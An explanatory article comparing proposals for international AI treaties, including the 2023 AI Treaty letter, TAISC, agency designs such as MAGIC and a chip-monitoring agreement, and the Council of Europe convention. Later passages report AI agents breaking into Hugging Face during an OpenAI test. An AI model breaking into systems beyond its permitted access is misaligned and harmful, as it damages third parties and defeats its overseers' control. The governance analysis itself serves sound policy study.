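# The AI Treaty campaign and other proposals for an international AI treaty

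## The AI Treaty letter of October 2023 and its draft treaty

An international AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states on how people and companies under their jurisdiction may build or use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed a growing number of such agreements or similar ones. Four of these approaches differ widely in what they would regulate. In October 2023, a small group of forecasters and AI policy researchers published an open letter asking governments to limit the computation used to train any one AI model. Around the same time, other researchers began to publish designs for an international agency that would supervise advanced AI. In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed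 a treaty that would halt AI development only under certain conditions. Of the four, states have negotiated and signed only the Council of Europe's convention, which leaves out most of what the other three would regulate.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Once negotiators agree on a text, each government decides whether to sign it. Under the general law of treaties, a state that signs must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's terms. It consents to be bound by them later, when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. The terms become binding on the states that have ratified only when the treaty enters into force, usually once a set number of states have ratified it.

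Decades can pass between a treaty's signing and its entry into force. Governments began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and more than 180 have done so. It still isn't in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and some of them, including the United States and China, have signed but not ratified. Anyone drafting an AI treaty must also decide whose ratification to require. Requiring American and Chinese ratification would let either country block the treaty, but omitting that requirement might let it take effect without the two countries whose companies build most of the leading models.

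### Training compute

Most proposed AI treaties would limit training compute, the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. For a language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × tokens (the words or pieces of words it learns from). For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

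One argument for limiting training compute is that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a regularity researchers call a scaling law, and more capable models can do more harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out the models worth a closer look.

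The other part is practical, because compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase the review takes from Girish Sastry and colleagues. A very large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and a building full of them draws enough electricity for outsiders to notice. Only a few firms can make the chips, so governments can withhold them. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer ran, how fast and for how long can multiply the three figures to get the total compute used. Algorithms and data can't be controlled this way because anyone can copy them onto a drive.

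The inference from compute to danger is the weak step. Scaling laws are patterns that researchers have observed so far and may not hold, and critics such as Sara Hooker argue that this makes compute a poor proxy for risk. Scholefield and colleagues report problems with the alternatives too. Drafters find a model's architecture hard to quantify, have no standard measure of data quality, and cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Experts also disagree about which compute to count. Some would count only the main training run, while others would add the compute that developers spend on later refinement and on running the finished model. The choice matters more since 2024 because developers now get large gains from these later uses, which a limit on the main run alone would miss.

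### The letter and the people who signed it

Tolga Bilge led the campaign. Bilge was then a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen and a "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Bilge worked with Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety; Molly Hickman, a data scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute; Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect; and Siméon Campos, a co-founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI. They released the letter on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In it, they asked governments worldwide for a treaty against three kinds of catastrophic risk: misuse, systemic risks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

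The campaign's press release, PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), lists the most prominent signatories. They include Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who had recently briefed the UN Security Council; Bart Selman, a former president of the main association of AI researchers; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, co-founders of the Future of Life Institute. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Luke Muehlhauser, then on the board of Anthropic, also signed. A compute limit would restrain both companies.

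These people differed more than the list suggests in what they thought they were endorsing. Bengio wanted governments to agree that companies building models "beyond some level of computational capability should be demonstrably safe". Under his rule, a company that reaches the threshold must prove safety and may then train something larger, whereas a cap would forbid larger models whatever the evidence. The practical difference depends on what counts as a demonstration. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British government's AI safety institute, which tests advanced models, has stated that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A regulator who took "demonstrably" strictly would therefore end up with something close to a cap, while one who accepted today's tests as proof would stop very little.

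Marcus acknowledged that "no letter is perfect" and singled out the proposal for a joint laboratory. Selman wanted an agreement to control and manage the risks, and Yi Zeng stressed global consensus and the sharing of safe methods. None of the signatories PRWeb quotes endorses an absolute ceiling on model size.

Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation, cited the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as proof that states can set "enforceable and verifiable" rules for dangerous technology. The nuclear and chemical treaties have inspectorates, but the Biological Weapons Convention has none because negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. That makes it an awkward precedent for an AI treaty, since biology, like AI, is cheap, widespread and mostly civilian. Odlum's argument therefore supports a treaty with inspectors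 better than it supports treaties in general.

### Four components

The letter's first demand was a set of global compute thresholds, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. The press release omits this procedure, but it has legal consequences. If every change required ratification, the thresholds would always be years out of date, so the parties would have to let a standing body change them. Domestic lawmakers have already delegated this kind of decision. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lets an office in Brussels revise its threshold. Letting foreigners set a limit on a state's own industry is a bigger concession.

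Bilge's group also proposed a "CERN for AI Safety", modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 and fund jointly. It would pool money and expertise for safety research and serve as a platform for developing safe AI. The comparison with CERN fits the second role less well, because CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, and a laboratory that published its most powerful models would give every state the systems that the thresholds are meant to restrict.

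The press release omits the third component, "safe APIs". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer send requests to a model that stays on its owner's machines. Under the letter's plan, countries would get this kind of access to models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits. The idea is that a government that can already use a good model for its hospitals and schools has less reason to join a race to build its own. This works for economic motives, but much less well for a government that wants AI for its armed forces and would not want to depend on a service that others can switch off. The plan also depends on estimating the safe limits correctly, and present-day testing is weak.

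Last, an international commission would monitor compliance, a role PRWeb compares to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The drafters did not address enforcement, or what happens to a party that breaks the treaty.

The letter also gives no figure for the threshold, and it does not settle whether inspectors could enter a data centre without notice or whether military projects fall under the same rules. Such vagueness is normal in an open letter, and it probably helped to gather signatures from people who would have disagreed about the details. It also makes a signature weak evidence of support for any particular treaty.

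### TAISC

At the same time, Bilge was the lead author of a fuller text, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which the campaign presented as a first attempt at a concrete blueprint. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also do research on safety and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Several other drafters have set their own thresholds, and they disagree about whether any laboratory should have such an exemption.

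The lower line is stricter than it may look. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Six operations for each pair gives

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP,

about three times the limit. A model that was already three years old when the letter came out would have belonged to the joint laboratory. Small models cross the line too, if their developers train them for long enough. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that runs on a good laptop, has 8 billion parameters and learned from some 15 trillion tokens, which makes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. TAISC has no middle tier in which a company could get a licence by passing tests, so private developers would have had to stay below the level of both.

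The upper limit seems to be just above the best models of 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers have since gone well beyond that, and states that adopted the limit now would be banning a scale of training that companies reached long ago. Governments at the time were considering much higher thresholds and much lighter duties. On the day the letter appeared, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP to the government. TAISC would have banned a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP everywhere, but the order would not have required its developer to report it.

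Inspectors could have enforced the upper line more easily than the lower one. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in real training. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 chips for about 72 days to reach the upper line, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Reaching the lower line would take only 100 chips for 29 days. A hundred chips fit into a few cabinets, and many universities and mid-sized firms have that many. The detectability of compute is therefore a good argument for the ban but a poor one for the laboratory's monopoly.

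Algorithmic progress makes this worse. If better methods halved the compute needed for any given level of ability every year, matching GPT-3 would have taken less than 10^23 FLOP about twenty months after its release, before Bilge's group began writing. The two TAISC thresholds differ by a factor of 250, or almost exactly eight halvings. At that rate, if states had fixed both thresholds in 2023 and never changed them, by 2031 any company could lawfully train a model as capable as those the treaty initially banned for everyone. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models halves about every eight months, which would shorten the eight years to a little over five.

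This is why the letter insists on lowering the thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, think regulators may need to revise such numbers as often as every couple of months. But the lower the threshold, the harder violations are to detect. After eight halvings, the lower threshold would be 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in twelve days. No inspectorate could monitor every chip of that kind in the world. At some point the parties would have to either accept that older abilities will spread or control who owns chips. A later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes the second approach. It also limits training by FLOP, and states would verify the limit by tracking chips.

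### What became of the campaign

Bilge's group had one immediate request, which was for the summit to set up a working group with broad international support to develop a treaty blueprint. The governments at Bletchley Park instead issued a declaration that did not include such a group. SiliconANGLE (2023) described the declaration as about 1,300 words long and backed by 28 countries and the European Union, and reported plans for two more summits, in South Korea and France. The signatories, including China and the United States, agreed to study dangers such as cyberattacks and biological hazards together and to deal with risks inside their own borders, according to *Countries and Tech Giants Collaborate on Global AI Safety Regulation*, a newsletter report on the summit. The closest thing to a joint drafting exercise that followed was an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio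 chaired, with contributors from 33 countries. It was published in January 2025 and takes no position on a treaty.

The letter received some coverage, including in InCyber's *First International Declaration on Risks of AI*, which discussed it alongside the declaration. Trustless Computing Association's *Partners*, a page by an allied organisation, puts the number of signatories at "hundreds of top AI experts", a rough figure rather than a count.

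That association convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024, naming it after a failed American proposal of 1946 to place nuclear technology under international control. The campaign, which the coalition calls AITreaty.org, is one of its ten member organisations. The coalition's president, Rufo Guerreschi, calls all ten NGOs, but the Trustless Computing Association describes AITreaty.org as an initiative that still hopes to become one. The association also credits it with leading a collaborative effort to draft a treaty. The coalition is small, with total funding of 60,000 dollars and an all-volunteer team, according to Guerreschi. It tries to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, a strategy that has little in common with an open letter to the world's governments. AITreaty.org's membership is therefore weak evidence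 that the letter campaign is still active.

Bilge has moved on to other work, writing *A Narrow Path* in 2024 with Andrea Miotti, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The plan assumes that AI could cause human extinction and sets out a response meant to hold for at least 20 years. It calls for states to coordinate that response, so that no one power imposes it on the rest. *A Narrow Path* still favours regulating compute over parameter counts, because compute is easier to monitor, but Scholefield and colleagues also note an interest in measures based on training data.

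By 2025 Bilge was a policy researcher at ControlAI, an advocacy group with a simpler demand than any in the letter. Its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI, with no FLOP threshold. Such a ban is easier to explain to a legislator than a FLOP threshold, but it is harder to verify, since inspectors can count chips but have no agreed test for superintelligence.

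It is unclear whether the treaty campaign is still active under its own name. In September 2025 Bilge still listed both the letter and TAISC on a social media profile. Bilge's most recent work is for ControlAI. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a 20 August post written with Miotti, discusses a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models cross the company's own danger thresholds.

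## Designs for an international AI agency, 2023 to 2026

The AI Treaty letter called for a commission to monitor compliance, which its organisers compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. States without nuclear weapons declare their material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that this system involves over 700 facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The IAEA verifies compliance but cannot enforce it. It can only report a cheating state to the UN Security Council, whose members may impose sanctions, authorise force or do nothing. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite sanctions.

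In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. The IAEA shows that governments will let foreign inspectors into sensitive buildings in return for a benefit, in this case access to civilian nuclear technology. AI chips, like uranium, are scarce, physical and countable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of possible bodies, describes inspections of large data centres as "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards".

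*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the limits of the nuclear analogy. The nuclear powers all want to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty inspectors verify only the declarations of states without one. AI inspectors would have to start with the leaders, the United States and China, which have no such common interest. The inspectors would also see algorithms that a rival could copy. Referring violations to the Security Council is slow and highly political, while AI changes quickly.

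### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues therefore propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than send international inspectors into the leading companies. It would check that each state has written common safety standards into its law and can enforce them. The closest model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators and publishes the results, but imposes no penalties itself. The United States can then ban the airlines of a country that falls short, and few airlines want to lose the American market.

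A country might have a promising AI company and a data centre of 5,000 chips but no AI regulator. The IAIO's standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Because nobody in the country issues these licences, the IAIO's auditors refuse to certify it. Certified states then stop importing products that rely on the country's AI, which could include the company's model and cars with software from that model. They may also stop selling the country chips. The company loses foreign customers and can't easily replace its hardware, so it presses the government to comply. If the government can't afford a regulator, it can ask the IAIO to monitor the company, and the government then only has to impose penalties. Certification ends the trade restrictions. In the stronger version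 of the scheme, the country must also apply the same restrictions to all uncertified countries.

That last condition addresses a common problem in treaties, where each member would rather leave the punishing to others. Here every member's domestic law already contains the restrictions, and members would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. But the pressure depends on the size of the club. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others could follow in a cascade.

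The scheme has other gaps. A customs officer can't tell which model wrote a car's software. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a project into its defence ministry. A data centre just too small to need a licence could also train a model that does need one, and it wouldn't have to report the training because only licensed data centres must do so. At the rate used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chip, about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

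### A global cap and a single laboratory

Andrea Miotti, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path* with Bilge, proposed a ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The treaty would set two compute thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, states must regulate developers, who have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, states must ban all AI systems, including military ones. The ban extends to possession and use, so a state that joined in 2023 would have had to switch off GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The lower threshold would cover very small developers, since a single H100 can perform 10^21 FLOP in 29 days.

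Miotti's draft is much less specific about compliance. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, report suspected violations to the Security Council and promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would verify the rest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar promise about nuclear disarmament, and more than fifty years later the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Miotti's treaty would enter into force once any two states ratified it. That avoids the deadlock of the nuclear test ban, but two countries with no AI industry could bring the treaty into force without restraining anyone.

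The definition of computation in Miotti's proposed treaty would need fixing before any state signed. It covers only operations in 32-bit format, which is precise but slow, while developers do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of the computation in a large training run.

A month earlier, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, had proposed an institution that would be the only body in the world allowed to train models above such a cap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. TAISC, by contrast, would have capped its joint laboratory as well. MAGIC's member states would order companies that rent out computing power to refuse jobs above the threshold, and would later track chips and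 deny them to non-member countries. *Taking control* (2023) combines the consortium with the global cap, on the reasoning that a laboratory without competitors has no need to hurry.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that cloud companies already measure how much computing their customers use, so governments would need no new monitoring at home. This works for a start-up that rents its chips, but less well for a company like Google, which owns its data centres and would be policing itself. They say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

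### Chips in monitored buildings

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published the most detailed of the three designs in November 2025. It aims to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks) for decades if necessary. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

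Scher and colleagues would make training above 10^24 FLOP illegal. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to disclose its code and data in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Runs below 10^22 would not need permission. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 such models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, so Scher and colleagues try to prevent large modifications rather than use. They also count operations in whatever format the developer uses, which closes the gap in Miotti's definition.

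Verification would rely on monitoring AI chips. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, into declared buildings under continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose that size because 16 of these chips, running efficiently in an 8-bit format, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a modest model in secret, but training a forbidden one would take far longer. The difficulty is finding clusters this small. Scher and colleagues say that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, sites with 1,000 are uncertain, and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

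Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would TAISC's, so the agreement also restricts research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so after two and a half years one chip could do the work of 16. The agreement would therefore ban or control research on more efficient training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Parties couldn't fund, teach or publish banned research. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The designers estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number, but some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics.

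Enforcement starts with sanctions and visa bans and can escalate to sabotage or air strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never joined. Parties agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, which waives their own objections but not the rights of states outside the treaty. Many lawyers also reject the broad reading of self-defence that Scher and colleagues rely on.

Any party can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, either can block an inspection of its own territory. The agreement partly makes up for this weakness by expressly permitting spying and providing asylum for whistleblowers, but the two governments would use these methods on each other even without a treaty.

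Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaks of secrets through inspections and create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. Because the chips would survive, a state that broke out of the agreement might build something dangerous before others could respond. The plan also assumes that training is the main danger and that running existing models is fairly safe, which its designers thought was broadly true in August 2025. If a finished model could do serious harm, inspectors would have to watch what people do with it, which would be far more intrusive.

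### What each threshold triggers

The table adds PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt to training above 10^25 FLOP. The last column gives the time that 100 H100s would need at 4 × 10^14 operations per second each.

| Training compute | Proposal | What it triggers | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti | Regulation and proof of safeguards | 7 hours |
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Advance approval and monitoring | 3 days |
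| 10^23 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of older models | 29 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Trager and colleagues | Licence from a national regulator | 9½ months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Miotti; Scher and colleagues | Ban | 9½ months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Hausenloy and colleagues | Ban for everyone except MAGIC | 9½ months |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI | Pause | 8 years |

Four of the proposals set a threshold at 10^24 FLOP but differ on how to treat models that reach it. A company planning such a model would need a licence under the first proposal and would have to abandon the model under the second and third. The fourth would reserve such models for MAGIC, which might hire the company's staff.

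### Should an international laboratory be exempt?

Supporters of an exemption argue that it would allow research and encourage countries to join. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to start with models at the level of GPT-4, rebuild them in forms that people can understand and control, and move to more capable ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. Some failures may appear only in large models, so researchers could be slow to learn how to prevent them if nobody trains such models. A country with no hope of winning the AI race would also gain a say in the only project still running and a share of its discoveries.

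Critics reply that a system nobody can control is as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a private one. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also allows no exemptions. The MAGIC proposal itself acknowledges that techniques for safer small models could leak and make the largest models more powerful, that broad membership conflicts with secrecy, and that concentrating research in one place might slow it down.

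Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC must stop if it cannot prove a model safe. As with Bengio's demand for demonstrable safety, much depends on what counts as proof. A strict standard would keep MAGIC near the level of 2023 and make its exemption of little use, while a loose one would let it continue on incomplete evidence, as critics fear. The governments judging the proof would be the ones that had paid for the laboratory and were waiting for its benefits.

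The recruitment argument seems weaker than the research argument, because states can share medical or scientific AI without training anything above the cap. Scher and colleagues would instead encourage states to join by allowing only members to own large clusters of chips. The research argument is harder to dismiss, and their agreement leaves some room for it. The technical body could authorise training above 10^24 FLOP for safety evaluations, self-driving cars or medicine, subject to an American or Chinese veto. They also suggest that a jointly monitored development project might be one of the conditions for eventually lifting the ban. The two camps therefore disagree more about what people must know before such a laboratory opens than about whether it should ever exist.

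### Is a new agency feasible?

Some scholars doubt that governments will create any strong new body. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead. Huw Roberts and colleagues, writing in the journal *International Affairs* in 2024, prefer to strengthen existing bodies and coordinate them better, since rivalry between the great powers would probably cripple a central agency. The usual reply is that existing forums rely on voluntary commitments, which a government can drop when they become burdensome.

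*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier proposal for an international AI organisation, concludes that a body with binding powers would be more effective, but that states will at first be reluctant to grant such powers.

But the reply overstates the difference between binding and voluntary bodies. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has no founding treaty, yet governments work hard to stay off its lists because banks avoid the countries on them. Trager and colleagues use it as a model and note that the IAIO would not need powers from a treaty either, because national trade laws would compel compliance.

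For a 2022 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. They found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance, which consistently succeeded. In other fields, such as human rights, security and the environment, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to improve results.

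Trager and colleagues cite this work to support enforcement through trade. The trade treaties it covers regulate trade itself, while the IAIO would restrict trade as a penalty for something else, so the finding about those treaties helps their case less than it seems to. The finding about enforcement fits better, as does the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on gases that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol restricted trade in those gases with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member has since ratified it, but gases are easier to recognise at a border than AI. On the same evidence, Miotti's draft looks weakest, because it leaves most of the enforcement mechanisms to later talks.

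### What the UN has set up instead

No government is known to have formally proposed any of the three designs. When the Scher agreement appeared in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in July 2026, its abstract still acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist.

The UN has chosen a much milder approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which deal only with non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts assess published research and report once a year without prescribing policy. It resembles the scientists who advise governments on climate change far more than the IAEA. In the dialogue, governments discuss AI governance with companies, academics and civil society. It first met for two days in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance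 amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Neither body can inspect a data centre, set a binding limit or punish anyone.

The UN panel can still influence the debate. In September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, on AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test by OpenAI. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair and a signatory of the AI Treaty letter, as saying that the conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The break-in is also evidence against agreements that monitor only training, because finished models carried it out.

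Calls for something stronger grew that month. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the inspectorate for chemical weapons, pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments had already learned to manage. A candidate to succeed Guterres wanted rules for AI like those for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). World leaders at the General Assembly then urged restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building", none of which requires an agency, but asked for practical solutions.

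Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI equivalent of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). This is a fair objection to policing finished models, which anyone can copy, but a weaker objection to counting chips.

Guterres made the most specific official request on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He asked governments to agree by the following year on a multilateral framework with independent, credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). The wording could describe an inspectorate or another panel. American support looks doubtful for now. When President Trump brought AI executives together in September, they signed an agreement that relies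 mainly on self-regulation. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) also points out that Guterres is about to leave office after ten years, so his successor will be in office when the deadline arrives.

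## The Council of Europe convention on AI, signed from 2024 and not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a regional organisation rather than a UN body, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Ten states founded the Council in 1949, and it works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People often confuse it with the European Union, which is a separate organisation. The Council's 46 members include all 27 EU countries and 19 others, among them Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which all members have ratified and a court in Strasbourg enforces.

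Work on an AI treaty began well before Bilge's letter. A committee of experts outlined one in December 2021, and a successor committee negotiated the text. Eleven non-member states joined the talks, according to an explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024): the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. China did not take part, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. Foreign ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*, and governments began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September.

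The negotiators drew on the Bletchley declaration, among other texts, but were mostly thinking of more ordinary harms. Their examples include harms from AI that distributes welfare benefits, rates borrowers, screens job applicants or helps the police.

### What a framework convention does

A framework convention commits its parties to general duties and leaves the details to later agreements or to each party's own law. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for instance, required little more than research and cooperation. Limits on particular gases came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The preamble to the AI convention likewise allows for "further instruments" on specific issues (Council of Europe, 2024).

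Parties could in theory agree on such an instrument to set a compute threshold, but they would be attaching it to a human rights treaty that exempts most research and all national defence. Amending the convention itself would be even harder, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The Council's framework conventions also do not always gain protocols. The one on national minorities has been in force since 1998 and still has none.

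### Whom and what it covers

The convention applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has no threshold for size or training compute, so it covers a small model that helps decide who gets parole, but probably not a very large one that sorts holiday photos. In principle it covers a system's whole life, from design to retirement. Article 3 narrows this scope according to who runs the system and what they use it for.

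Public authorities must follow all the convention's rules, and so must private firms that act for them, such as a contractor that runs software for a city council. For other private firms, each party can either apply the convention's main chapters or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. The explanatory report adds that a party need not pass new laws for these firms and that voluntary measures may be enough. A government could therefore try to meet a binding duty largely through company pledges, as long as it could argue that they dealt with the risks.

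Three signatories had made declarations by late October 2026, and the Dutch government's treaty database reproduces them on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl). Norway will apply the convention's rules to private firms. The EU will do the same by enforcing its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they are.

Article 3 also contains three exemptions:

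- A party may leave out activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law, including human rights law.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether, so a party has nothing to decide.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

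### A benefits office, an unreleased model and a weapon

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to check disability claims and stops someone's payments because the model rates the claim as probably fraudulent. The office is a public authority, so the convention fully covers its use of the system, even if a contractor runs the model. The government must have rules for assessing the system's risks and, where appropriate, for testing it before first use. It must also ensure that the claimant can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority with power over the matter.

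Without such safeguards, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign.

A claimant might get less protection in a federal country, which can reserve the right to limit its obligations to fit its constitution. Where a matter belongs to its states or provinces, the central government may then only have to inform them of the convention's provisions and encourage them to comply. American states run many benefit programmes, so even full ratification by the United States might not help someone claiming state benefits in Ohio.

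TAISC, Miotti's treaty and the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would all forbid a company from training a frontier model with 10^26 FLOP. Under the Council of Europe convention, if the company has not released the model, the training run generally falls within the research exemption and needs no licence or approval. Only two provisions still apply to such research, and neither restrains the company. Parties are called on to enable supervised test environments, and they should exchange information about risks that arise in research, in both cases only "as appropriate".

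The company could lose the exemption because of how it tests the model. Trying out a medical chatbot on real patients would probably count as testing that could interfere with rights. A security test that reaches other people's computers, as OpenAI's did when its agents broke into Hugging Face, might also count, at least if the agents could access personal data. A lawyer might also argue that training a model that could kill people threatens the right to life. But the exception is for "testing or similar activities", which is an odd way to describe a training run, and no court could overrule a government that disagreed with the lawyer.

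Once the company releases the model, the convention applies to it and, according to the explanatory report, in principle to its design and development. By then the training is over, whereas compute caps are meant to stop a dangerous run before it starts. Because the company is a private firm, its government also chooses which measures apply. The EU's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. Other parties to the convention don't have to adopt that rule.

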